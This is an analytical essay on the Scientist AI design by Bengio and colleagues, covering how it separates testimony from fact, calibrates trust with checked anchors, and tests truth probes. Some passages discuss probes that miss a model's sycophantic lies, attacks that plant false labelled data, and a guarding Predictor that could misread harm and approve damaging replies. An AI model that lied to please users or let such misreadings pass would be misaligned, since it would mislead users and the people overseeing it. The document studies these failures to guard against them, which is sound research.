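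Paraphrase and translation rule out a variable that tracks one wording, but not the theory in the last row, because people can express it in any language. To rule out such a theory, Bengio and colleagues rely on their argument that giving a variable the wrong meaning compresses the record poorly. When there is too little surrounding evidence to determine a variable's meaning, they want the predictor to express uncertainty or decline to answer.

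The method also relies on consistency within explanations. Suppose the predictor gives probability 0.9 to "the inspector reported a crack" and 0.95 to "the dam has cracked" given that report. The probability of a crack must then be at least 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.86. If the predictor gives 0.1, training penalises the mismatch, which discourages the predictor from offering a plausible argument and then ignoring it. The penalty only enforces consistency between the steps, so the conclusion can still be wrong if the predictor overestimates the inspector's reliability.

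For a predictor trained only on chemistry books from before Lavoisier's experiments, claims about phlogiston would have been consistent across paraphrases and translations, and would have followed from one another. They fit poorly with the fact that metals gain weight when heated, which chemists knew from weighing the metals.

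## Measurements, proofs and running code as anchors

The claim about the weight of a heated metal was an anchor, a claim that somebody can verify by measurement, proof or running code instead of by testimony. Anchors let a learner compare what people believe directly with the facts, which testimony alone does not allow.

### Checking a sample of days

In the earlier example, three writers copied a radio bulletin that announced fog on 60 per cent of days, and their logs could not show how often there was fog after an announcement (u) or without one (v). Suppose the harbour master now runs a fog sensor on 100 days chosen at random. The bulletin announces fog on 60 of them, and the sensor detects it on 48 of those. The sensor also detects fog on 4 of the other 40 days. The estimates are

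u ≈ 48/60 = 0.80 and v ≈ 4/40 = 0.10

The consensus solution requires u = 1 and v = 0, so the 16 days on which the sensor and the bulletin disagree rule it out. An unused latent requires u = v, but the estimates of u and v differ by ten times the standard error of the difference.

For a share p estimated from n checks, the usual 95 per cent interval is

p ± 1.96 √( p(1 − p)/n )

This gives 0.70 to 0.90 for u and 0.01 to 0.19 for v. Four hundred days would halve the width of both intervals. The number of days needed doesn't depend on the length of the logs, so a little over a year of readings could calibrate a century of entries, as long as the bulletin was equally accurate throughout.

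Anchors also change what training rewards. On the checked days, the training program can score the network's probability for T against the sensor. After an announcement, a network that assigns 0.99 probability to what was announced has an average loss of 0.93 nats, while one that assigns 0.80 has an average loss of 0.50.

The same arithmetic applies to common beliefs in general. Suppose someone checks a random sample of widely believed claims. The table gives the margin of error, in percentage points either way, for the estimated share of false claims.

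| Claims checked | 1% are false | 5% are false | 20% are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | too few errors to tell | 4.3 | 7.8 |
| 400 | 1.0 | 2.1 | 3.9 |
| 1,000 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Four hundred checks easily separate a body of opinion that is wrong 5 per cent of the time from one that is wrong 20 per cent of the time. If opinion is wrong about one claim in a hundred, it takes about 300 checks to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one error. Errors also cluster by subject, so a developer would want a separate sample for each kind of claim. Checking 400 claims of each of twenty kinds would mean 8,000 checks, which takes little effort if a computer can do them and a great deal if each one is an experiment.

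### Errors that nobody can check

The calculation assumes that errors on the checked claims resemble errors on the unchecked ones. Let c be the share of claims that anyone can check, e₁ the error rate of common belief on those, and e₂ its error rate on the rest. The overall error rate is

e = c e₁ + (1 − c) e₂

Suppose that one claim in ten is checkable, and that common belief is wrong about 2 per cent of the checkable claims and 20 per cent of the others, or 18.2 per cent overall. A sample of 1,000 checked claims gives an estimate of about 2.0 per cent, plus or minus 0.9 percentage points, and a sample of 10,000 narrows the margin to 0.3. A learner that takes this estimate as the overall rate becomes more confident in the wrong figure as it checks more claims. Without any assumption about the error rate among the uncheckable claims, the learner can conclude only that the overall rate lies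 between 0.2 and 90.2 per cent.

We should expect such a gap because people take more care when someone might catch them out. A town council may report the reservoir's level accurately, since anyone can read the gauge, but lie about why it put off repairs. A chronicler may get the date of a battle right but blame the defeat on a general his patron disliked. A builder may be exact about last year's costs but too hopeful about next year's completion date. A network that learned from the checkable claims how much to trust text would be overconfident about the others, for example giving a probability of 0.98 to a widely believed claim about the council's motives when 0.80 was right.

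Checkable claims are also unrepresentative in practice. *LLMPEDIA* (2026), an encyclopedia that language models write from memory, includes an audit of 20,092 claims. As the subjects became more obscure, the share of claims the audit confirmed fell from 94 to 56 per cent, the share it could not verify rose, and the share it found false stayed under 2 per cent. The paper concludes that the model does not assert more falsehoods about obscure subjects. The figures don't establish this, because the audit could not verify at least 42 per cent of claims about the most obscure subjects, so up to 44 per cent could be false.

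Some training methods deliberately exclude claims that can't be checked. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026), which aims to make long answers more factual, does not count a claim as verifiable if it is subjective, purely hypothetical, or unconditional speculation about the future. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes a similar gap in research that uses language models in place of volunteers. Some researchers show that a model matches people on part of the evidence, then rely on it for hard-to-reach groups or past attitudes without statistical adjustment.

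A partial remedy is to look for claims that could not be checked when they were made but can be now. When a government opens its archives after several decades, historians can compare what ministers said in public about their reasons with what they wrote in private. This gives a small sample of the hard-to-check claims, though the private papers are testimony too. Bengio and colleagues assume, but have not tested, that truth variables will keep their intended meaning in domains with few direct facts.

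### How much testimony each kind contains

Bengio and colleagues treat only measured values, the output of executed programs, and proven statements as direct facts. But even these usually reach a model because a person wrote them down.

Developers who run a program themselves don't have to trust a forum post about what it prints, so its output contains very little testimony. Someone may still have to decide whether the output is correct. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) uses programs to check solutions to scientific computing tasks, and tested its checker against two human annotators on 200 cases. The annotators agreed on 96 per cent of cases before settling their differences. Compared with their final judgements, the checker wrongly accepted two cases and wrongly rejected two. The errors concerned how much numerical inaccuracy to allow and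 when two shapes count as the same. The rates of wrong acceptance and wrong rejection are each 2 per cent, but each is based on only about 100 cases, so the 95 per cent interval runs from 0.2 to 7 per cent.

A proof checker such as Lean verifies every step of a formal proof, so nobody has to trust the author's reasoning. However, a person or a model must judge whether the formal statement means the same as the English one, and a mistake in a definition can produce a valid proof of a different claim. An ordinary published proof is a report that its author and referees found no gap.

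Instrument readings depend more on testimony, because somebody calibrated the instrument, chose which readings to keep and entered them in a table. Instruments can also fail. In 2011, physicists on the OPERA experiment in Italy reported neutrinos that seemed to travel faster than light, and later traced the result largely to a badly connected fibre-optic cable. An accurate reading can also mislead. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect laboratory emissions tests and fully control emissions only during them, so working instruments recorded figures that did not hold on the road. Bengio and colleagues assume that nobody has selected the data to mislead, and they leave such attacks out of their analysis.

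Replicating an experiment reduces dependence on any one team, as long as the laboratories don't share a faulty method. But readers learn about replications from journals. If twenty laboratories test a drug that does nothing, and each has a 5 per cent chance of a false positive, we should expect one to find an effect. A journal that prints only positive results will publish that result and leave out the other nineteen.

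An image records light rather than a claim, but a photograph of a frozen lake doesn't show which lake it is or what year it was. That information comes from the caption, which is testimony. People also stage, crop and generate pictures. Developers have to take much less on trust when the data come from their own cameras and sensors, with the time and place recorded automatically, although somebody could still tamper with the device.

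Forecasts become anchors once the outcome is known. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a claim that it rains in Montreal on 1 January 2030. No text written before that day can contain the answer, so a network cannot do well by repeating what it has read. Some testimony remains, from whoever settles the question, often using news reports, and from whoever chose a question that would have a clear answer. The Scientist AI's design also requires that the results of releasing a prediction not influence the training run that produced it. Developers may add those results only as ordinary observations in a larger dataset for a later run.

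### What text can teach without anchors

Some researchers doubt that a model can learn even the meaning of claims from text alone. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) summarises Bender and Koller's 2020 argument. They define meaning as the relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate by them, and point out that the training data contain only the expressions. One reply is that text includes indirect evidence of meaning. For example, programmers write tests stating that x equals 3 after a line that sets x to 3, and most of these tests pass.

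*Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) studies how much a learner could learn about meaning if it could ask whether two expressions have the same value in a given context and always got the right answer. The first theorem covers languages in which an expression has the same value wherever it appears, as 2 + 6 does in arithmetic. For each expression, the learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order and stops at the first one with the same value. Two expressions are equal exactly when their searches stop at the same string, so the learner can represent equality perfectly without knowing what any string refers to.

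The second theorem covers expressions whose value depends on context. Each language in the proof has a hidden number M, and its programs contain a function that returns True when n is less than M, where n varies by program. M can be infinite, in which case the function always returns True. Suppose the largest n the learner has asked about is 1,000. It would have received the same answers whether M was 1,001 or infinite, so it can't know whether the function always returns True. However, if n never exceeds a million, the learner can find M with about 20 questions, each halving the remaining range.

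Merrill and colleagues do not prove anything about natural language, though they expect it to be harder. Their standard also allows no mistakes, and they leave open what images would add. In their section of *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), Christopher Potts and five co-authors concluded that it may be premature to doubt that future models could understand language, since they knew of no definitive reason why models could not.

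This debate is about meaning, and a learner that understood "the dam has cracked" perfectly would still have to decide whether to believe it. Merrill's learner has an advantage over a reader of web text, because every answer it gets is correct. But the second theorem raises the same difficulty as the checkable claims. All the cases the learner has tested fit a rule that fails just beyond them, and only an assumption about the untested cases can exclude that rule.

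### Training on checked answers

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that the usual training objectives would lead models to make errors even if the training text had none. In one of its examples, a large open model was told to give a date only if it knew it, but gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

Training on checked answers gives a more direct signal. *TruthRL* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to reward a model according to a checker's verdict on its answers. This consistently reduced hallucination in models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, and the smaller models gained relatively more. The quality of the checker mattered as much as the design of the reward. With a cruder, rule-based checker, the trained model hardly ever hallucinated, but it gave so few meaningful answers that its overall truthfulness score was negative.

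The better checker was itself a language model, so the method still relied on some testimony. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) relies on testimony more openly. It trains a model to judge whether claims are true. The training labels come from another language model, which compared each claim with a July 2025 copy of Wikipedia. The trained judges did much better than untrained ones on the test sets. But the labels show only whether Wikipedia supports a claim, so training would reward a judge for repeating any mistake that Wikipedia's editors share.

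### From easy cases to hard ones

Developers can check easy claims more reliably than hard ones, so several experiments have trained models on easy questions and tested them on hard ones. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, used science, mathematics and general knowledge questions with known answers. Easy meant high school and hard meant college, for example, or two to three reasoning steps against six to eleven. They measured the share of the possible improvement that easy labels recovered:

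(score with easy labels − score with no labels) / (score with hard labels − score with no labels)

A model that scores 50 per cent with no labels, 58 with easy labels and 60 with hard ones would recover 80 per cent of the improvement that hard labels give. Models with 7 to 70 billion parameters usually recovered between 70 and 100 per cent. Hase and colleagues suggest that easy examples draw out knowledge the model already has, whatever the difficulty of the question. They also found that performance may begin to decline when the examples are much easier than the questions.

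Transfer may be weaker from hard problems to easy ones, which matters because proofs and programs are often harder than the everyday claims a user asks about. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) fine-tuned a mathematics model on easy problems, hard problems or both. The model did best with both, and it did worse when it moved from easy to hard problems or from hard to easy.

Probes of a model's internal state give similarly mixed results. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes trained on simple statements also worked on multiple-choice questions, but when the researchers used one to filter a model's answers, only 64 per cent of the answers it accepted were right. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that probes transferred well between simple kinds of fact but poorly to harder ones, whatever the wording of the prompt. *The Truthfulness Spectrum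 Hypothesis* (2026) found that probes trained on plain facts failed to detect lies that a model told to please a user. Probes trained on every kind of example together did well on all of them, which suggests that anchors have to cover the kinds of dishonesty a system will meet.

A model can also label harder cases itself and train on those labels. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) trains a model on sums of numbers of up to 10 digits, then on its own answers to sums of 11 to 18 digits. The model recovered from random errors in its labels, but its own systematic errors did more harm than random ones when the labels were about equally accurate.

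Transfer can even come and go during training. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, showed models some obvious truths and falsehoods, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, then asked about common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. Copies of the same model saved at different points in training switched repeatedly between favouring what is true and what sounds true, while their scores on standard tests stayed stable. In a related test, where a misleading pattern in the examples competed with simple arithmetic, a 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy went from 81 per cent to zero and back to 82 as its training text grew from 2.17 to 2.21 trillion tokens (word fragments). The researchers suspect that shallow and general methods compete for the model's limited capacity. Larger models were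 steadier but switched in the same way on harder tasks.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, come closest to testing whether a probe trained on checkable claims also works on contested ones. They trained a probe on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, and compared it with methods that use no labels. In a 70-billion-parameter model, the probe scored 0.87 at telling malicious computer commands from safe ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. No method without labels exceeded 0.75 when nearly all its training examples were safe. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the probe scored only 0.67.

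Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points on mathematics problems when the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of the solutions. The researchers also used statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, each with one label for accuracy and an unrelated one for political stance. When they asked the smaller model which statements were true, nearly all the methods, including the probe trained on numbers, gave answers that matched political stance better than accuracy. Canavan and colleagues warn that such a failure could go unnoticed in use, because people most need these methods where they have no correct labels to test them against.

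## Separate notation and compulsory truth variables

Bengio and colleagues' 2026 design for the Scientist AI tries to work around this shortage of correct labels by extending the meaning of truth from checked claims to unchecked ones. The training data use one notation for facts and another for things people said, and the system has to consider whether a claim is true each time it explains why somebody made it. LawZero's announcement of the design, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), describes the difference in notation as "someone claimed X is true" versus "X is true".

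### One letter, step by step

Suppose J. Moss writes to the *Valley Gazette* on 3 March 2024 that the dam above the town has cracked. An ordinary language model would train on the words of the letter. The first stage of the Scientist AI, called contextualization, instead turns the letter into a record, something like "J. Moss stated in a letter to the Valley Gazette on 3 March 2024: The dam has cracked." The record is true as long as Moss wrote the letter.

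"The dam has cracked" also exists as a separate statement in factual syntax, with no speaker attached. Bengio and colleagues reserve this notation for measured values, program outputs, proven statements and hypotheses. Here the statement is a hypothesis, so the system has not been told whether it is true. Some sentences make no claim and exist only as records. "Hello!" becomes "Yoshua uttered Hello!", and "Red is the best color" becomes a statement about what somebody prefers.

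The second stage trains the Predictor, a neural network that assigns probabilities to statements. A companion network, the Explainer, proposes statements that might account for a record, such as that cold weather made the dam groan that week or that Moss wants to buy land cheaply. Under Requirement 4.6 of the paper, whenever a record asserts x, the Explainer must include x itself, in factual syntax, among the possible explanations. The Predictor then assigns x a probability, as it does for the other proposed statements.

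Suppose Moss is one of the townspeople from the earlier rumour, who have a 0.9 probability of saying the dam has cracked if it has and a 0.3 probability if it hasn't. Before the letter, the Predictor should give the crack a probability of 0.01. It then gives the letter a probability of 0.306, as before. When there are more explanatory statements, the system samples their truth values and averages the results.

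After training, a user can ask about "The dam has cracked" in factual syntax, with the letter as context. The Predictor can answer directly, and should give a probability of 0.029. It can also answer more slowly by using the Explainer. Suppose the Predictor gives a probability of 0.9 to the statement that cold weather caused the noise Moss heard. The probability of a crack is 0.01 if that statement is true and 0.20 if it is false. The weighted average is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.20, which is again 0.029, and the user can also read the explanation. A final layer of ordinary code may withhold an answer that the Predictor predicts will cause harm.

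The system can still answer questions about what people say or write. Bengio and colleagues point out that one can define a statement such as "the next word of the letter is *cracked*" and ask for its probability, so in principle the Predictor could do everything a next-word model does.

### What the compulsory variable can and cannot enforce

Requirement 4.6 ensures that a truth variable exists for every claim anybody makes, and that the Predictor gives it a probability. It doesn't fix how the variable relates to the claim. Let q be the probability that the dam has cracked, a the probability that Moss writes the letter if it has, and b the probability that he writes it if it hasn't. When the letter appears, training adjusts q in proportion to

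(a − b) / [ a q + b (1 − q) ]

which is the slope of the logarithm of the letter's probability. For Moss it is 0.6/0.306, or about 1.96, so the letter pushes q up. If a equals b, the slope is zero and the letter has no effect on q. The system could therefore include the variable in every explanation and never use it.

Suppose the same calculation covers many townspeople, 30.6 per cent of whom write such a letter. Each person who stays silent pushes q down by 0.6/0.694, or 0.86. On average, the upward pushes from letters and the downward pushes from silence cancel exactly, and they would cancel for any other values of q, a and b that also predict letters from 30.6 per cent of people. All four world models from the simulated town predict that rate, including the one in which everyone is right. All four also comply with the requirement, because each contains the variable "the dam has cracked"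 and gives it a probability.

Bengio and colleagues claim only that the requirement "helps prevent collapse" by making the model represent the truth of a claim separately, and that the variable gets its intended meaning from its place in a network of other constraints. For this they rely on the compression argument and the consistency rules from earlier sections.

The table sets the measures in the design against the four failures in the earlier tests.

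| Measure | Copying solution | Consensus solution | Unused latent | Misread question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text becomes "S said x" | Discourages: x is no longer a given fact, though T may still follow A | Leaves open | Leaves open | Leaves open |
| Each record carries its source, venue and date | Discourages: trust can vary by source | Discourages only where some sources saw the facts for themselves | Leaves open | Leaves open |
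| Measurements, proofs and program outputs enter as facts | Blocks on checked claims that people get wrong | Blocks on checked claims that most people get wrong | Blocks on checked claims that other evidence predicts | Blocks where facts and talk differ |
| "x" is a compulsory explanation of "S said x" | Leaves open | Leaves open | Discourages: T is always available | Discourages: factual syntax has its own role in training |
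| Probabilities of related claims must fit together | Blocks where people contradict each other | Leaves open if the popular view is consistent | Leaves open | Blocks where people may stay silent |

The last entry follows from the negation rule. If the system interpreted "the dam has cracked" as "the next townsperson will say so", it would answer 0.32. For the denial, it would answer 0.29, because a townsperson denies the rumour with probability 0.1 if it is true and 0.3 if it is false. The two answers should add up to 1, but they add up to 0.61 because many townspeople say nothing about the dam.

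The consensus solution is the hardest to exclude. Only the checked claims rule it out completely, and only for the kinds of claim that people can check.

Training must also stop the Predictor from answering 1 to everything. Every record in the data is true by construction, because contextualization turns doubtful claims into true reports that somebody made them. A network trained only to predict whether records are true could therefore score perfectly without learning anything. Bengio and colleagues add variables for which statement appears as each item in the data, so that the system has to explain why this record appeared and not another. They also require that any training objective reach its minimum only at the exact Bayesian posterior, but do not commit to a particular formula.

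### Whether models use the labels

A source label helps only if the model learns to treat records differently depending on who is speaking. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) suggest that a model can pick up from training which sources deserve more trust, without being taught this directly. They ran experiments on meta-learning, or learning how to learn, in language models and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

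The fine-tuned models that answered correctly for Alice and wrongly for Bob provide some related evidence, because changing the name in the question was enough to change the answer. But those models were trained on answers for both names, so they could learn that Bob is unreliable as they would learn any other pattern. The records in the Scientist AI's data include a source but not its reliability, and the system has to infer the reliability of most sources from testimony.

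Labels can also fail to change what a model learns from the text that follows them. Suppose a developer puts "The following statement is false" in front of "The dam has cracked" and trains a language model on both. Next-word training still rewards the model for predicting "cracked" after "the dam has". The model would have to learn separately that the warning should affect its answers to questions about dams. The Scientist AI's training avoids part of this difficulty because it scores the probability that Moss made the statement, and the statement itself has its own variable. The network still has to represent Moss's assertion and the dam's condition differently, although both are described in the same words.

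The models Suzgun and colleagues tested often failed to distinguish a speaker's false belief from fact. Extra training might correct this, but a difference in notation alone may not.

Source labels also have to be accurate. The dam engineer's report of a crack had a 0.90 probability of being true because she reports a crack in only one sound dam in a thousand. If someone forges such a report for one sound dam in a hundred, that rate rises from 0.001 to 0.011 and the probability falls to 0.45. When Bengio presented the design in a talk, an audience member asked how it would cope with people who plant false data once they know how the labelling works. He replied that developers must make sure that a record attributed to a web page came from that page. The 2026 paper adds that a planted falsehood counts only as evidence that somebody wrote it, but that this doesn't rule out attacks on the labelling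 system itself.

### Who decides what counts as a fact

During contextualization, before the Predictor receives any data, a person or program must decide whether a sentence makes a claim, who made it, and whether the claim is a direct observation. Bengio and colleagues say what this stage must achieve but don't provide a finished method for it.

Requirement 4.6 is difficult to apply to reported speech and sarcasm. If the *Gazette* writes that the mayor said that Moss thinks the dam has cracked, the newspaper's own claim is about the mayor. Applying the requirement once produces a variable for whether the mayor said it. The system must apply it again to the mayor's statement, and then to Moss's belief, to reach a variable for the dam. If someone writes a sarcastic letter saying that the dam is "in perfect condition, as always", they mean the opposite, and the labelling system has to recognise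 this.

Labelling testimony as fact does much more harm than labelling fact as testimony. If the system files an engineer's direct measurement as something she said, the probability of a crack is 0.90 when it could have been 1. If it files Moss's letter as a fact, the Predictor gives a probability of 1 when it should have been 0.029. No later evidence can lower that figure, because Bayes' rule never revises a probability of 1. This is a good reason for Bengio and colleagues' rule of treating a source as testimony unless it is clearly a measurement or a proof.

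Recording a false claim as a fact can also distort estimates of a source's reliability. Suppose an inspector correctly reported that the dam was sound. We start out 90 per cent sure that he is careful. A careful inspector would miss a real crack only 2 per cent of the time, while a careless one's reports are no better than a coin toss. Once "the dam has cracked" is in the data as a fact, his report looks like a mistake, and the probability that he is careful drops to 0.018/(0.018 + 0.05), or about 0.26. The system would then give too little weight to his accurate reports on other dams.

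Before the paper came out, Rob Wiblin asked Bengio who would choose the facts, in an interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast. Wiblin expected people trained in the humanities to be alarmed by a database of statements treated as certainly true. Bengio answered that a small percentage of errors would make little difference, and that some facts are easy to obtain, especially machine-verified proofs and the outputs of computer programs. He thought scientific data might need their own notation, because instruments can be noisy and experimenters can cheat. A false fact like the inspector's would do less harm in that notation, because the system could still doubt it.

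The paper illustrates factual syntax with "The Earth orbits the Sun". Astronomers inferred this from many measurements, so it isn't an instrument reading, a theorem or a program's output. The pipeline's designers decided that the inference was safe. They are surely right here, but the example shows that the boundary between observation and accepted theory depends on somebody's judgement.

The facts developers choose affect what the notation comes to mean. Wiblin suggested that an early version could start with facts that 99.9 per cent of people would accept, and Bengio agreed that the plan was to build a rough first version. If developers chose every fact this way, the consensus solution would fit them perfectly, because each would be both true and generally believed. Facts from running programs avoid this problem, because a developer can run a program that nobody has discussed and get a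 true output that no one has an opinion about.

Philosophers disagree about whether moral claims can be true or false at all. Bengio and colleagues reply that everyone can agree on whether a person said "torture is wrong", so this dispute doesn't affect the record of what was said. But somebody still has to decide whether "torture is wrong" gets a truth variable. The researchers say that their accuracy argument covers only claims with a definite truth value, and that the system is not guaranteed to arrive at moral truth.

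### From theorems to town politics

Most facts that developers can label come from mathematics, programming and the natural sciences, but most questions that people argue about concern motives, history, politics and health, where nearly all the evidence is testimony. The Predictor could therefore learn what factual syntax means in claims about a sorting program but not in claims about a mayor.

Bengio and colleagues give two replies. First, their compulsory truth variables mean that training uses factual syntax in every domain where people make claims, including domains with no labelled facts. Second, the data will also contain medical studies, replicated measurements and other scientific observations. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio said that the system could not be trained without any verified claims, but that their main purpose is to teach it a way of speaking. He said it hardly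 matters for human psychology whether some theorem is true, as long as the system learns from the theorem how to express a property of the world, so that people can later ask about psychology in the same way.

The reply about compulsory variables is weaker than it seems. They make the Predictor practise factual syntax in politics, but the slope calculation shows that this practice rewards any meaning that predicts what people say. The labelled facts would have to single out the right meaning, and several meanings fit them. For a program that has been run, "x is true" and "a competent person who checked would accept x" hardly ever differ. In politics there may be no way to check, and then the second phrase could mean "x is what experts accept", which isn't the same as x being true.

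Wiblin said he could imagine the approach carrying over well to subjects like psychology, or failing completely. Bengio expected that if it failed, the system would lack confidence and give probabilities far from 0 and 1, which is what users should want from a system that doesn't know. That would be a safe failure, but it would be much worse if the system confidently carried over a slightly wrong meaning. The number-trained probe of Canavan and colleagues is a reason to worry about this, because it followed political stance more than accuracy.

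### When "x is true" means "people accept x"

Wiblin also doubted that today's models are as gullible as Bengio had suggested, since they mostly reject conspiracy theories. Bengio agreed, but said the stronger evidence is that models reproduce mistaken beliefs most people share, such as those behind discrimination. He expects the Scientist AI to resist these beliefs better because its explanations must fit everything else it has learned. But such beliefs produce the consensus solution, which the table shows is the failure the design does least to block. Flat-Earth claims are easy to explain as the beliefs of a small group because they contradict nearly everyone else, whereas a prejudice held by a whole society has few written opponents, and people can build a consistent account around it.

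Bengio and colleagues want the Predictor to be uncertain when the evidence doesn't settle a variable's meaning and, on safety questions, to give weight to any hazardous reading the evidence supports. This is a sensible goal, but a network that is already confident in the wrong meaning will not detect the ambiguity.

They also argue that occasional misreadings don't threaten their safety case, because serious harm would require many errors in the same direction. Their example is a mental-health chatbot whose replies the Predictor must approve. Harming 100 initially healthy users over 100 critical exchanges each would take 10,000 wrong approvals. If each error had a probability of 0.01 and the errors were independent, the probability of all 10,000 occurring would be 10^−20,000. They add that this figure is only illustrative and that their theorem doesn't assume independence.

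Truth-assertion collapse would be a single error that affects all the answers at once. Suppose the Predictor reads "this reply will harm the user" as "people would say that this reply will harm the user". It would then approve every reply whose harm is too gradual for people to remark on, in all 10,000 exchanges. If training had a 1 per cent chance of producing this misreading, the chance of all those approvals would also be about 1 per cent. Bengio and colleagues accept that a systematic collapse of this kind would be dangerous, but argue that it must be rare among networks with a similar training loss and that training has no particular reason to favour it. But copying and consensus may be easy for a network to learn, in which case ordinary training would favour them without any signal about the harm they cause.

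Another objection is that the system learns from a fixed set of observations, which often can't show which of two linked events caused the other. Suppose newspapers print rumours about certain banks, and those banks then fail. The rumours may have come from people who knew the banks were weak, or the rumours themselves may have made customers withdraw their money. The design rules out theories in which a later event causes an earlier one, but both explanations pass that test. Which explanation is right doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know how likely a bank is to fail, given the rumour, but it does matter for a system that has to predict what will happen if it publishes its own answer.

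### Knowledge the system does not put into words

In the original problem of eliciting latent knowledge, the variables inside the model have no names, so nobody knows which one represents the diamond in the vault. In the Scientist AI, each variable is a sentence, and records and hypotheses use the same words. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that this partly avoids the problem, because people can ask about any hypothesis they can put into words. The consistency penalty also discourages the system from offering an argument and then ignoring it.

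In his talk, Bengio described what would remain unsolved. He asked the audience to think of the Predictor as sorting statements into true, false and unknown. At worst, it labels a statement unknown even though it has learned the answer. But with enough data and computation, people can rely on its "true" and "false" labels. He considers this enough for safety, because a cautious operator will not act on an "unknown".

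Few interesting claims are certain either way, so he extends the argument to statements about probabilities. Whether the dam has cracked may be uncertain, but whether the evidence gives the crack a probability below 0.05 is a mathematical question with a definite answer. In Moss's case the probability is 0.029, so the answer is yes. A system that answers such questions correctly is honest about what its evidence supports. The argument depends on "the dam has cracked" having the same meaning in the system as it does for the user. If in the system it means "people accept that the dam has cracked", all these answers can be correct and still mislead the user.

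### Tests and prototypes

Bengio and colleagues want developers to test the assumptions about meaning in any real system. Besides the minimal-pair queries and consistency checks described earlier, they suggest testing factual syntax on kinds of statement that appear in the training data mostly as testimony, because the design depends on factual syntax transferring to such statements.

Pairing "the dam has cracked" with "Moss said that the dam has cracked" exposes a system that confuses the claim with the record, but a consensus system would pass. To catch that too, a tester has to pair the claim with "most townspeople would say that the dam has cracked" and choose a rumour that spreads whether or not it is true. In the earlier version where 60 per cent of people would repeat the rumour even if the dam were sound, a consensus system gives both statements a probability of nearly 1, although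 the claim's probability should be only 0.015.

In his talk, Bengio also suggested checking a truth variable by comparing what it means to the system with what the same sentence means to an ordinary language model. This would catch a variable that had drifted to an unrelated meaning. It is less useful against collapse, because an ordinary language model may itself answer a question about the dam with what people would say.

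Nobody has yet published results from these tests on a Scientist AI. LawZero's website lists research including an overview of the design, the 2025 paper and a study of whether language models can detect changes to their own activations, but no trained Predictor. LawZero describes the 2026 paper as a formal case that rests on assumptions and proposes experiments to test them.

Bengio described two such experiments to 80,000 Hours. In one, his team would train small models, with fewer than 10 billion weights, from scratch on the relabelled data and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same text. In the other, they would continue training a large existing model with the new notation and objective, and measure whether it gives fewer deceptive answers. The second is much cheaper, but the mathematical guarantees no longer apply. The paper specifies that the Predictor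 should not start from an existing language model, which has already learned from text that doesn't separate facts from testimony.

Any loss of ability has been hard to measure. Bengio said that most of the openly available models his team tried scored worse on standard benchmarks after a little extra training of any kind, probably because their developers had fitted them too closely to those benchmarks. A drop in score after the new training would therefore not show that the new notation caused it.
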